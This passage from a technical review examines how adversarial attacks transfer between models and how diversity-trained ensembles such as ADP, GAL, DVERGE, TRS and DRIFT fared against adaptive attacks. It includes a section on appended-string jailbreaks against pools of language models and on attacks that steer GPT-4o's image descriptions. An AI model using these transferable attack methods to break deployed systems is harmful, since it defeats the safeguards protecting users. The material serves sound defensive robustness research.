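If shared fragile features cause transfer, changing the training data should help more than changing the seed, but superficial changes do not seem to be enough. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) trained one network on the original MNIST images and 14 others on copies altered by different reversible transformations. Attacks made on one altered version with two common gradient methods usually fooled the models trained on the others. A reversible transformation preserves all the information in an image, which may be why the networks still shared weaknesses.

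Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning Against Transfer Attacks*, found a much larger effect when models trained on separate data. They compared two kinds of output-averaging ensemble on CIFAR-10. In the ordinary ensembles, every member trained on the full dataset. In the others, each member trained on its own share of the images, with its own tuning of the learning rate and two related settings. The attacker crafted inputs on several substitute models with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. With three, five and seven members, the ordinary ensembles had robust accuracies of 31%, 35% and 37%, while the separately trained ones had 60%, 70% and 74%.

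In a statistical analysis, separate tuning was associated with a gain of 34.5 percentage points in robust accuracy, and each extra member with a gain of 2.9 points. Varying the architecture, the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule had no significant effect. But the separately tuned members were also trained on separate data, while the members of the ordinary ensembles shared theirs, so the experiment doesn't show which difference helped. Splitting the data also reduced accuracy on unaltered images, because each member had less training data. Accuracy was 87% with three members and 81% with seven, while the ordinary ensembles of five and seven members reached 94%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, separate tuning made no significant difference, perhaps because the ordinary ensembles already resisted about 95% of attacks.

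### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network scans an image with small filters, while a vision transformer divides it into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. Because the designs differ so much, they might share few weaknesses. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks. They crafted attacks on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, using 1,000 photographs and a budget of 16. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each model misclassified under three of the attacks.

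| Model | Type | Basic repeated-step attack | With momentum | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (source) | Convolutional | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 36.5 | 57.9 | 98.8 |
| MobileNet-v2 | Convolutional | 33.6 | 53.4 | 98.6 |
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 17.7 | 37.4 | 98.7 |
| ViT | Transformer | 7.5 | 14.5 | 90.6 |
| PiT | Transformer | 11.7 | 22.5 | 95.3 |
| Visformer | Transformer | 14.4 | 26.2 | 97.1 |
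| Swin | Transformer | 15.7 | 28.1 | 96.3 |

The basic attack fooled the other convolutional networks 29% of the time on average and the transformers 12%. The momentum version carries part of each step's direction into the next, which makes it depend less on the details of the source model's loss. OPS, the strongest attack in the comparison, combines gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed inputs. It fooled the convolutional networks 99% of the time and the transformers 95%. Changing the architecture therefore protected substantially against the basic attack but hardly at all against OPS, at least with a budget of 16.

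A target's own weaknesses can also matter more than its similarity to the source. Wang and colleagues used ViT to craft another attack, this one designed for transformers. It fooled VGG-16, a convolutional network, 80% of the time, but PiT, a transformer, only 61% of the time. Adding VGG-16 to a fleet of transformers would make the fleet more diverse but also add an easier target.

*The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) measured some of the same combinations. With the momentum attack and the same budget, its ResNet-50 attacks fooled a ViT 35% of the time and Inception-v3 52% of the time, compared with 14.5% and 37% in the table. The two papers used different test images and step sizes, and perhaps different versions of the models. A published rate for a named pair of networks is therefore only a rough guide to the rate for another pair with the same names.

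How the source model was trained made a larger difference. When Jiang and Chen replaced the standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained source, the average success rate on four other architectures rose from 44% to 76%. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern across 32 source-target pairs for each combination of training types, and the effect was strongest when the targets were also adversarially trained. Adversarially training every model in a fleet can therefore make a captured model more useful for attacking the rest.

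### Counting attacks against a whole pool

Pairwise rates don't show how many different attacks an enemy needs to defeat most of a fleet. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measure this number directly. For an altered input x′, let C(x′) be the set of models that it fools. In a pool of M models, their measure, systemic adversarial robustness, is

$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta}=\frac{1}{M}\min_V\left\{|V| : \left|\bigcup_{x'\in V} C(x')\right|\ge (1-\delta)M\right\}$$

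V is a set of altered inputs, all within the budget, and |V| is its size. The attacker wants the smallest set that fools at least a share 1 − δ of the models, where a model counts as fooled if at least one input in the set fools it. With δ = 0, the attacker has to fool every model. If no set fools enough models, the score is 1.

Suppose a pool has six detectors, A to F. One altered image fools A, B and C, another fools D, E and F, and a third fools B, C, D and E. The first two images together fool all six detectors, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. In a second pool of six, no image fools more than one detector, so the attacker needs six images and the score is 1. Each detector in both pools is fooled by at least one image, so testing the detectors one at a time would give the same result for both pools.

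Choosing the fewest sets that together cover a list is called the set-cover problem, and solving it exactly is impractical for large pools. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a greedy method. They search for one input that fools as many models as possible, remove the fooled models, and repeat with the rest. In the example, this method would start with the image that fools four detectors. It would then need one image for A and another for F, for a total of three images when two would be enough.

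If each search finds the best available input, the greedy count is at most 1 + ln τ times the true minimum, where τ is the number of models to be fooled. When all eight models in a pool must be fooled, that factor is about 3.1. If each search finds an input that fools only a fraction α as many of the remaining models as the best one would, the factor rises to 1 + (ln τ)/α. Nobody can observe α for a real attack, so the reported counts are upper limits, and a determined attacker may need fewer inputs.

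They first applied the measure to three pools of 20 MNIST classifiers. The models in the least diverse pool differed only in their starting weights. Those in the middle pool had the same simple design but were trained on different samples of the data, with different random image distortions and training settings. The most diverse pool also mixed architectures, with 16 convolutional networks and four simpler ones. With a budget of 0.05 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1 (about 13 on the 0-to-255 scale), the most diverse pool required many more distinct attacks than the other two, and it still required more at larger budgets.

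Some of that advantage may come from stronger individual models. The most diverse pool had an average accuracy of 99.2%, compared with 98.0% and 98.3% for the others, and most of its models were convolutional networks. A model that resists every attack also raises the score, whether or not its weaknesses differ from those of the other models.

### Shared teachers

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. It's an efficient way to pass on abilities, but students of the same teacher may also pick up the same weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this by training a digit classifier as the teacher and using it to label 240,000 further digit images. They then trained the 20 models of their most diverse pool on those labels. The number of distinct attacks needed to fool 85% of the pool fell substantially, while the average success rate of attacks on individual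 models hardly changed.

They then tested language models, using attacks that append a string of text to a harmful request. An attack succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer. They fine-tuned the models in each pool on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and then on answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to break every model in a pool.

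| Pool | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |

Most of the total decline came after the first teacher for the eight-model pool and after the second for the six-model pool. Breaking only half of the eight models took about 2.0 attacks at first and 1.4 at the end. Other attack methods gave the same general trend.

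A shared weakness is a plausible explanation, but fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests in general. If every model in a pool becomes easier to break, fewer attacks will usually be needed for the pool, even if the models have not become more alike. In a separate pool of ten small models, the number of attacks needed for 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness fell by only 5.3%, which suggests that more than a general loss of resistance is involved. A better test would be to give each model a different teacher and check whether the number of attacks still falls, but the paper doesn't include one. The paper also gives inconsistent numbers of harmful requests, listing 100 from one collection with the results and 25 from another among the settings, so a small difference such as 4.072 against 3.824 should be treated with some caution.

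Shared origins also matter for image models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studied programs that recognize faked images of people. For one of its two attacks, transfer depended most on whether the source and target had exactly the same backbone, the network that extracts features from the image. For the other, transfer was more closely associated with shared pretraining and training data. Detectors in a fleet could likewise share weaknesses if their developers start them all from one pretrained network or use one large model to label all the training images.

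### Crafting one input on many substitutes

An attacker who doesn't know which model the target runs can design a single input to fool many substitutes at once. Wang and colleagues trace this method to Yanpei Liu and colleagues, who proposed averaging several models' predicted probabilities in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2017). Later versions average the losses. If the attacker has T substitutes, f₁ to f_T, and wants the label y, the task is to find the permitted image x that minimizes

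$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}L(f_i(x),y)$$

A change that exploits a quirk of one substitute lowers only one term of this average, so the search tends to find changes that work on many substitutes. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) supports this with a theoretical analysis in which an attack transfers worse the more information it contains about its particular substitutes.

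In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the momentum attack fooled the four transformers 23% of the time on average when crafted on ResNet-50 alone, and 54% when crafted on all four convolutional networks together. Adding three substitutes therefore removed much of the protection from using a different type of architecture, even though none of them was a transformer. However, OPS reached 95% from ResNet-50 alone, so a better attack method can raise the success rate more than extra substitutes do.

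*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) compared sets of 4, 10 and 20 substitutes and found that larger sets worked better. With 20, attacks aiming for a chosen wrong label almost always succeeded within 50 queries. But the method needs answers from the target, which an enemy on the ground would rarely get from a drone.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, went up to 64 substitutes without querying the target. They used public image classifiers from many design families, a budget of 8 and five chosen wrong labels. The success rate on models outside the set followed

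$$\text{success rate}=\alpha\log T+C$$

where α and C are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of T adds the same number of percentage points, until the rate approaches 100%. Going from 1 substitute to 64 takes six doublings, and the first three take the attacker only to 8, so half of the total gain comes from the first eight models. With few substitutes, success also varied considerably with which ones the attacker happened to use.

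More substitutes helped against hardened targets too. Liu and colleagues report improvements of more than 20% against adversarially trained models and more than 30% against a defense that uses an image generator to clean the input. They also crafted images on 12 public image encoders and tried them on commercial chatbots of the time. GPT-4o's description mentioned the attacker's chosen object in 22% to 58% of cases with a budget of 8, depending on the object, and in 52% to 99% with a budget of 16. This measure was generous, because an attack could count as a success even if the description also mentioned the real object.

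All the image classifiers in the scaling experiment, both substitutes and targets, were trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether the formula holds for a detector trained on data that the attacker doesn't have. Liu and colleagues also derive a theorem about large numbers of substitutes, but it assumes that the substitutes are drawn independently from one population of models. They acknowledge that their public models do not meet this condition and that the logarithmic rule is an empirical finding.

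As Liu and colleagues added substitutes, the models' gradients increasingly conflicted and partly canceled out. Plain averaging still benefited from extra models, but less than methods that look for directions on which the gradients agree. One such method, CWA, is part of their main attack. But in the four-substitute tests by Wang and colleagues, CWA fooled the transformers 40% of the time on average, compared with 54% for plain averaging. Those tests used a larger budget, fewer steps and no chosen label, so CWA's advantage may depend on the setting.

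Variety among the substitutes also helps the attacker. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) recommends combining different architectures with different training methods, partly because normally and adversarially trained models have distinct weaknesses. In the production file-classifier study, training more substitutes made transfer attacks nearly as successful as direct attacks on the target.

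In the deepfake study, a single source using one of the attacks fooled a target only 7.2% of the time on average. But for the median target, an attack from at least one available source worked on 96.9% of images. Different sources fooled the target on different images, so a low average for single sources was not evidence that the target was robust. The higher figure is a best case for the attacker, who would need to learn which version works on each image. An enemy who can print only one sheet for each truck and never sees the drone's output would do much worse.

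### Why reported rates vary so much

Two 2026 studies of deepfake detectors report average transfer rates of 7% and 90%. The 7% rate is the single-source average just described, and the 90% rate comes from *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026). In that study, a four-step attack with a budget of 9 fooled four other detectors, on average, nearly as often as the one it was crafted on. Both rates depend on the models, the images, the attack and the definition of success, so neither describes deepfake detectors in general.

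Attacks transfer far less often when they must produce a particular wrong answer (targeted) than when any wrong answer will do (untargeted). In tests by Wang and colleagues, OPS fooled ViT 91% of the time in untargeted attacks but only 13% of the time in targeted ones. Plain averaging over four convolutional networks had targeted success rates below 1% on all four transformers. Liu and colleagues had to cut the budget to 2 in their untargeted tests because success would otherwise have quickly reached 100%. Hiding a truck is closer to the untargeted case, since any answer other than "truck" will do, so low targeted rates could give a defender false confidence.

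Weak attack settings also make targets look safer. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that adding a small random change before a single-step attack made the attack transfer much less between ImageNet models. Jiang and Chen studied a common option that randomly resizes and pads the image at every step. With a standard source, it raised the average success rate of attacks from 44.0% to 58.6%, but with an adversarially trained source, it lowered the rate from 76.0% to 65.7%. A tester who leaves this option on with an adversarially trained source would therefore underestimate the threat.

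Tests on small images can reverse the ranking of source models. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, Jiang and Chen's standard source model fooled its targets 84% of the time with a budget of 8, while two adversarially trained sources succeeded only 29% and 25% of the time. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16, the adversarially trained sources worked much better than the standard one. The targets also differed, so image size may not be the only reason. Results from digits and tiny photographs are therefore weak evidence about a detector that works on full-size aerial images.

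Studies also count successes differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* counted only attacks that had worked on the source model, which gives a transfer rate in the strict sense. Wang and colleagues count every altered image that the target misclassifies, which can include images the target would have misclassified unaltered. They also warn that some researchers test images in a high-precision format without saving them as ordinary picture files. Saving rounds the pixel values and may weaken the attack.

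Serrano and colleagues trained all five of their detectors on one collection of videos. When they tested attacks on faces from a second collection, a setting they call "cross-dataset", the success rate of attacks between detectors fell from 89.8% to 66.7%. The rate for attacks on the source detector itself also fell, from 99.6% to 65.1%, so having the target's own weights no longer gave any advantage. The detectors were also much worse at recognizing fakes in the second collection before any attack. The lower transfer rate therefore reflects unfamiliar test images and does not show that different training data protects a fleet. Testing that would require training the source and target on different data and attacking both with the same images.

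## Ensembles trained to fail differently, and the attacks that broke them

Ordinary models trained for the same task share many weaknesses, even when their designs differ. Several research groups have therefore trained the members of an ensemble together and penalized them for sharing weaknesses. The ensemble averages its members' outputs, so if an attack fools one member, the others' correct outputs should outweigh the error.

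Papers on these ensembles often merge two claims. One is that the ensemble resists an outside attacker, who crafts the attack on substitute models and never sees the ensemble's weights. The other is that it resists an attacker who has every member model and can follow the gradient of the combined output. Once an enemy captures one platform from a fleet that shares an ensemble, only the second kind of resistance protects the rest of the fleet.

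### Combining weak defenses

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues tested whether several weak defenses combine into a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of how each worked, and succeeded on every image they tried.

Feature squeezing runs a classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colors and on a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the answers differ too much. Its inventors had reported 99.74% detection accuracy on handwritten digits. Warren He and colleagues attacked it by following the gradients of the original and smoothed versions together. Color reduction provides no useful gradient, so they checked whether each candidate image still fooled the classifier after its colors were reduced. Fooling an undefended digit classifier required an average change of 1.38, measured as Euclidean distance with pixels scaled from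 0 to 1. Color reduction alone raised this to 3.86, and the full combination to 4.76. On small photographs, fooling the combination required a smaller change (0.60) than fooling color reduction alone (0.95). Their search does not always find the smallest successful change, so all these distances are upper limits on the change needed.

The second combination had one general digit classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. The idea was that no attack could fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists at once. He et al. summed the losses of every member that could give a chosen wrong answer, and found images on which all of them gave it. The average change to an image was 2.50, 81% more than for a single classifier.

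The third combination used three separately developed detectors of adversarial examples and flagged an input if any one of them did. This increased the change an attack needed from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still invisible. Attacks built to evade one detector also evaded each of the others between 18% and 96% of the time, so the detectors shared weaknesses much as ordinary classifiers do.

The original tests of feature squeezing and the specialist ensemble used attackers who did not know that the defense existed. Against attackers who did know, combining each defense's parts made the attack somewhat harder in most cases but never stopped it. But nobody had trained these parts to have different weaknesses.

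### ADP: disagreeing about the wrong answers

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which lets ensemble members agree on the right class but makes them disagree about the wrong ones. Suppose each member gives a picture of a dog a probability of 0.7 for "dog". ADP rewards the members for spreading the remaining 0.3 differently, for example one over car, frog and ship and another over plane, truck and cat. An attack that pushes the first member toward "car" should then push the second toward something else, so their errors do not add up.

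For K members, training minimizes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}L(F^k(x),y)-\alpha H(\bar F)-\beta\log\det(M^{\top}M)$$

The first term is the members' ordinary loss, and α and β are weights. H is the entropy of the members' average prediction, which grows as the prediction spreads over more classes. Each column of M holds one member's probabilities for the wrong classes, scaled to length 1. For two members, the determinant is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between their columns. It is 0 if both put probability on the same wrong classes in the same proportions, and 1 if they put it on entirely different ones. Pang and colleagues prove that the determinant term has no effect without the entropy term, because the members could then minimize the loss by putting all their probability on the right class.

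ADP raised the robust accuracy of an ensemble of three small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 from 23.4% to 48.4% under projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard repeated-step attack. The attacker had full access to every network and could change each pixel by up to 0.01 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, or about 2.6 on the 0-to-255 scale. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose slightly.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the same trained ensemble with the same budget. They noticed that ADP had scored 31.0% against one attack at a larger budget, which seemed unlikely because an adversarially trained ensemble had scored only 27.8%. The original attacks had used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget long, so an attack that started from the unaltered image could reach the edge of the budget only if every step went in the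 same direction. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages.

| Attack on the ADP ensemble | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD attack, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the images that remained | 5% |
| The different attack, repeated | 0% |

The last attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary toward the original. PGD works outward from the original, so the two methods tend to fail on different images. Pang and colleagues had tried many attacks, but several were close variants of PGD and failed for the same reason.

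A second re-test of ADP appeared in *TRS*, which introduced a later method. Pang and colleagues had reported 82.8% robust accuracy on handwritten digits against PGD with a budget of 0.1. In *TRS*, 50 steps of PGD with the same budget reduced an ADP ensemble's accuracy to 4.5%. ADP scored 97.9% in the same comparison against a weakly tuned attack of another type, so a tester who used only that attack would have judged the ensemble nearly invulnerable.

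ADP controls what the members predict for ordinary training images but does not directly control how those predictions change when an attacker alters the image. This may be why the members still shared weaknesses.

### GAL: turning the gradients apart

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, worked on the gradients themselves. If a small change increases one member's loss, it should not also increase the others' losses. Their gradient alignment loss, or GAL, is

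$$\mathrm{GAL}=\log\sum_{a<b}\exp\big(\cos(g_a,g_b)\big)$$

where g_a and g_b are the loss gradients of members a and b with respect to the image. Training adds half of GAL to the members' average loss. Kariyappa and Qureshi wanted to reduce the largest cosine between any two members, but a maximum is awkward to optimize, so they used this smooth approximation. They also had to replace the networks' usual units. Those units have zero slope for half of their inputs, which fills the gradients with zeros and leaves little for training to adjust.

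The approximation can hide a pair of members whose gradients are closely aligned. Suppose two members of a three-member ensemble have gradients with a cosine of 0.9, and each has a cosine of −0.5 with the third. GAL is then about 1.30, roughly what it would be if all three pairs had a cosine of 0.2, even though an attacker could easily fool the two aligned members together.

Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed only resistance to outside attackers. Their attacker knew the network design and the training data, and crafted attacks on five substitutes trained in the ordinary way. The ensembles under attack each had five ResNet-20 networks. With a perturbation budget of 0.03 (about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale), the most effective of five attacks reduced an ordinary ensemble to 8.6% accuracy and a GAL ensemble to 50.0%. Tripling the budget reduced the GAL ensemble to 11.7%. On unaltered images, the GAL ensemble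 was 84.0% accurate, compared with 88.9% for the ordinary ensemble.

Adding adversarial examples from a separate, fixed model to the training data gave more protection. That method alone reached 65.9% at the smaller budget, and adding GAL raised that to 71.3%. This gain is much smaller than GAL's results compared with an unprotected ensemble suggest.

### DVERGE: dividing up the fragile features

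*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on the finding that separately trained networks learn the same fragile features. The method identifies the features that one ensemble member relies on and trains the others not to rely on them.

Training begins with ordinary networks. The procedure picks two random images, say a cat x_s and a dog x, and alters the cat until member A's internal response to it resembles its response to the dog:

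$$x'=\arg\min_{z}\|h_A(z)-h_A(x)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here h_A is the output of one layer of A, and ε limits the change to each pixel. The altered image x′ still looks like a cat to a person, but it contains faint patterns that A uses to recognize dogs. The procedure then trains member B to label x′ "cat", so B learns to ignore those patterns. Every member takes a turn in both roles, and the layer is picked at random for each pass through the data.

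Adversarial training pushes a network away from fragile features altogether, whereas DVERGE lets each member of the ensemble keep fragile features as long as the other members use different ones. DVERGE therefore loses less accuracy on unaltered images, but each member remains easy to fool.

In a three-member DVERGE ensemble with a perturbation budget of 0.03, attacks crafted on one member fooled another 3% to 6% of the time. The rate was 60% to 70% between ADP members. Attacks transferred between two of the three GAL members over 80% of the time, an imbalance that GAL's smooth approximation allows. DVERGE could also leave a weak pair. In one five-member ensemble, trained with a larger ε than Yang and colleagues chose for their main tests, 79% of attacks on the second member also fooled the fourth.

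Yang and colleagues then tested whole ensembles against outside attackers and against an attacker who had every member's weights. The outside attackers used either ordinary substitutes or substitutes trained with the same defense. An ensemble got credit for an image only if it correctly classified all 30 altered versions, which were made with three substitute ensembles and several attacks. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of five-member ensembles under attacks with a budget of 0.03.

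| Ensemble | Unaltered images | Outsider with ordinary substitutes | Outsider who copies the defense | Attacker holding every member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0.0 | not reported | 0.0 |
| ADP | 93.2 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| GAL | 91.1 | 33.3 | 9.2 | 0.5 |
| DVERGE | 91.9 | 55.0 | 26.7 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training | 78.6 | 73.8 | not reported | 48.5 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 83.4 | 76.6 | not reported | 42.2 |

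GAL and DVERGE did make outside attacks harder, so that claim partly holds, but much of the benefit depended on the attacker not knowing the training method. An attacker who trained substitutes with the same method, without seeing the defender's weights, cut DVERGE's accuracy from 55.0% to 26.7%. The captured-system threat model assumes that the enemy knows how the defense works, so 26.7% is the better estimate of accuracy under attack. Even that may be too high for current attacks, because newer methods such as OPS transfer far better than the momentum attack that Yang and colleagues used.

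ADP failed this test too. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) chose to test ADP because, if it prevents transfer between networks, attacks built on a substitute should fail. In the results from Yang and colleagues, these attacks succeeded on every image with a budget of 0.03. At 0.01, ADP kept 21.8% accuracy, compared with 9.4% for an ordinary ensemble.

Against an attacker with access to every member, diversity helped only at small perturbation budgets. At a budget of 0.01, the DVERGE ensemble kept 47.7% accuracy and the ordinary one 1.8%. DVERGE's accuracy fell to 19.0% at 0.02 and 5.2% at 0.03. This fits the theory of compound attacks, in which fooling five members with perpendicular gradients takes only about 2.2 times the budget needed for one. Increasing the ensemble to eight members raised accuracy at 0.03 to only 10.7%.

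A fleet that carries one shared DVERGE ensemble therefore loses most of its protection once an attacker captures one platform. Adversarial training holds up much better after a capture, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about 15 percentage points. Combining it with DVERGE recovered about five of those points and slightly improved resistance to outsiders, but reduced resistance to an attacker with all the weights. Yang and colleagues attribute this reduction to limited capacity, since a network that keeps more fragile features has less room for robust ones.

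DVERGE's developers reported these scores themselves, but they guarded against the mistake made with ADP. When they increased the number of attack steps from 50 to 1,000 for an attacker with all the weights, accuracy fell by no more than 1.2 points. In later tests on digits in *TRS*, a DVERGE ensemble kept 69.2% accuracy against PGD with a budget of 0.1 and 44.6% against a momentum attack with a budget of 0.15. DVERGE again did much better than ADP and GAL, although its protection shrank quickly as the budget grew.

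### TRS and LOTOS: smoothness and diversity together

*TRS*, short for "transferability reduced smooth" ensemble, adds smoothness to gradient separation because its transfer bounds depend on both. It also changes what counts as separation. GAL rewards two members most when their gradients point in opposite directions. In that case, a change that harms one member helps the other, and the members give contradictory answers. TRS uses the absolute value of the cosine, which is smallest when the gradients are perpendicular. For members F and G, the added loss is

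$$\lambda_a\,|\cos(g_F,g_G)|+\lambda_b\max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty<\delta}\big(\|g_F(\hat x)\|+\|g_G(\hat x)\|\big)$$

The second term penalizes the lengths of the two gradients at x̂, the point near each training image where they are longest. Shorter gradients limit the harm that a small change to the image can do. The penalty is applied at x̂ because a network can have a short gradient at the training image and a long one just beside it.

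The digit tests show how much this term contributes. In each one, the attacker had access to every ensemble member and ran PGD for 50 steps with a perturbation budget of 0.1.

| Training method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gradient separation only | 0.0% |
| Separation, with short gradients at the training image | 73.4% |
| TRS: separation, with short gradients throughout the neighborhood | 93.0% |
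| DVERGE | 69.2% |
| ADP | 4.5% |
| GAL | 4.1% |

A single-step attack with the same budget left the gradient-separation ensemble at 66.2% accuracy, so testing with that attack alone would have hidden the defense's failure. TRS also kept 85.1% accuracy against the momentum attack with a budget of 0.15. These are its developers' own results on easy images. They also do not show that diversity made TRS robust, because penalizing steep slopes around every training image would make a single network more robust too.

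LOTOS, which Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny describes in the 2025 thesis, is meant to keep the robustness that smoothing gives each network while undoing the extra attack transfer that smoothing causes between networks.

LOTOS works layer by layer. Apart from simple nonlinear units, a network layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which stretches some directions much more than others. If the corresponding layers of two ensemble members stretch the same directions most, a small perturbation along those directions grows in both. LOTOS trains the layers so that the directions one member stretches most are perpendicular to those the other stretches most. The thesis reports an efficient way to do this for convolutional layers.

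LOTOS targets transfer between ensemble members, so it helps most directly against an attack crafted on one of them. An attacker who has all the members can still look for an input change that combines several directions. The evidence for LOTOS comes from the group that developed it, so outside attackers with full knowledge of the method would need to test it before a defender could treat it as stronger than the earlier ensembles.

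*Two is Better than One* (2025) trains compact ensembles with one of four diversity methods, ADP, GAL, DVERGE or SoE. On ResNet-18, the four versions differed by less than two percentage points on every accuracy measure, so the choice of method mattered little there. The paper's formula for GAL also differs from the original, using a plain average of the cosines and an extra term for varied predictions. Results published under the name GAL may therefore describe different defenses.

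### Masked gradients

An attack that follows gradients can fail even though the model is easy to fool. The gradient may be zero, too noisy to follow, or distorted by rounding errors. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it has misled the developers of several ensembles.

A defense may be hiding its gradients if an attacker does worse with the model's weights than without them. Yang and colleagues saw this in an eight-member ADP ensemble. With a perturbation budget of 0.02, the ensemble scored 4.9% against an attacker who had every member's weights and only 0.4% against attackers who had none. The attackers without weights had more attempts at each image, but Yang and colleagues still thought the result suggested that ADP might be hiding its gradients.

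Tramèr and colleagues found a clearer case in an ensemble based on error-correcting codes. Its developers assigned each class a binary string and trained each member to predict one bit of it. The ensemble chose the class whose string best matched the members' predictions. The developers hoped these different tasks would stop attacks from transferring between members and the code's redundancy would correct a few errors. They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale).

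They also reported nearly 40% accuracy with a budget of 0.5. At that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray, so no classifier should do better than guessing, which gives 10% on ten classes. The error came from how the program calculated the loss. It mapped each member's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, turned the result into probabilities and took another logarithm. Small rounding errors at each stage ruined the gradient.

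Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing and the first logarithm and used a simpler loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes separately, started from five random points each time, and kept any successful image found along the way. These changes brought accuracy below 5%.

In the same paper, they attacked EMPIR, an ensemble of three networks that store their numbers with different precision and decide by majority vote. Coarse rounding makes the gradient unreliable, but the original code included a workaround. They averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran PGD on the average for 100 steps. Averaging is a poor match for a majority vote, because the attacker needs to fool only two networks, but the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5% with a perturbation budget of 0.031. EMPIR's developers had reported 13.5% with a budget of 0.1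 and 40 steps.

Tramèr and colleagues weakened 13 published defenses, including ADP, the error-correcting ensemble and EMPIR. Most of the developers had tried to test against an informed attacker, but they had often reused attacks designed for other defenses.

A prominent ensemble defense failed in a similar way in 2024. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined predictions from several layers of one network, which received noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Attacks on it produced changes that looked to people like the target class, which seemed to show that the network had learned robust features. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) found that the random noise and the rule for combining predictions severely masked the gradients. Using standard techniques for attacking such defenses, and changing each pixel value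 by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, they reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

### DRIFT

Guesmi and Shafique designed DRIFT to survive an attacker who knows all its parts. It leaves an existing classifier unchanged and puts four small trainable filters in front of it, which the system chooses among at random. Each filter slightly adjusts the image. Guesmi and Shafique argue that DRIFT does not rely on gradient masking, because the filters are differentiable, so an attacker can calculate exact gradients through them.

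Training the filters combines four losses. One keeps the classifier accurate on unaltered images, and another trains the filters to resist attacks crafted on the classifier alone. The other two separate the filters' gradients. The more effective of these is

$$\mathbb{E}_w\left[\cos^2(u_i,u_j)\right],\qquad u_i=\nabla_x\big(w\cdot M(f_i(x))\big)$$

M is the classifier, f_i is a filter, and w is a random set of weights on the class scores. The vector u_j is the same gradient for another filter. The formula compares how each filter changes a pixel's effect on the classifier's decision. The last loss similarly compares the filters alone.

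DRIFT with a ResNet classifier had 84.7% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images. The paper tested it against attacks with a budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, and highlights 60.2% accuracy under an informed PGD attack. That attack averaged gradients over random draws of the filters, but it approximated each filter's gradient even though the exact one was available. With exact gradients, accuracy was 53.8% in the same table. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, reduced it to 50.1%.

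The separation losses account for nearly all of this. Without them, accuracy against the informed attack was 3.7%. Either DRIFT's filters really have different weaknesses, or the losses produce gradients that this attack cannot follow. The paper's results give some reason to suspect the second.

An attack that ignored the filters reduced accuracy to 53.4%, slightly below the 53.8% of the informed PGD attack. Tramèr and colleagues treat this kind of result as a warning sign, because knowledge of a defense should help the attacker. The uninformed attack used a more advanced optimization method, and Guesmi and Shafique do not report results for that method with knowledge of the filters. The informed attack also ran for only 40 steps, while PGD needed about 250 to reach its full effect on ADP.

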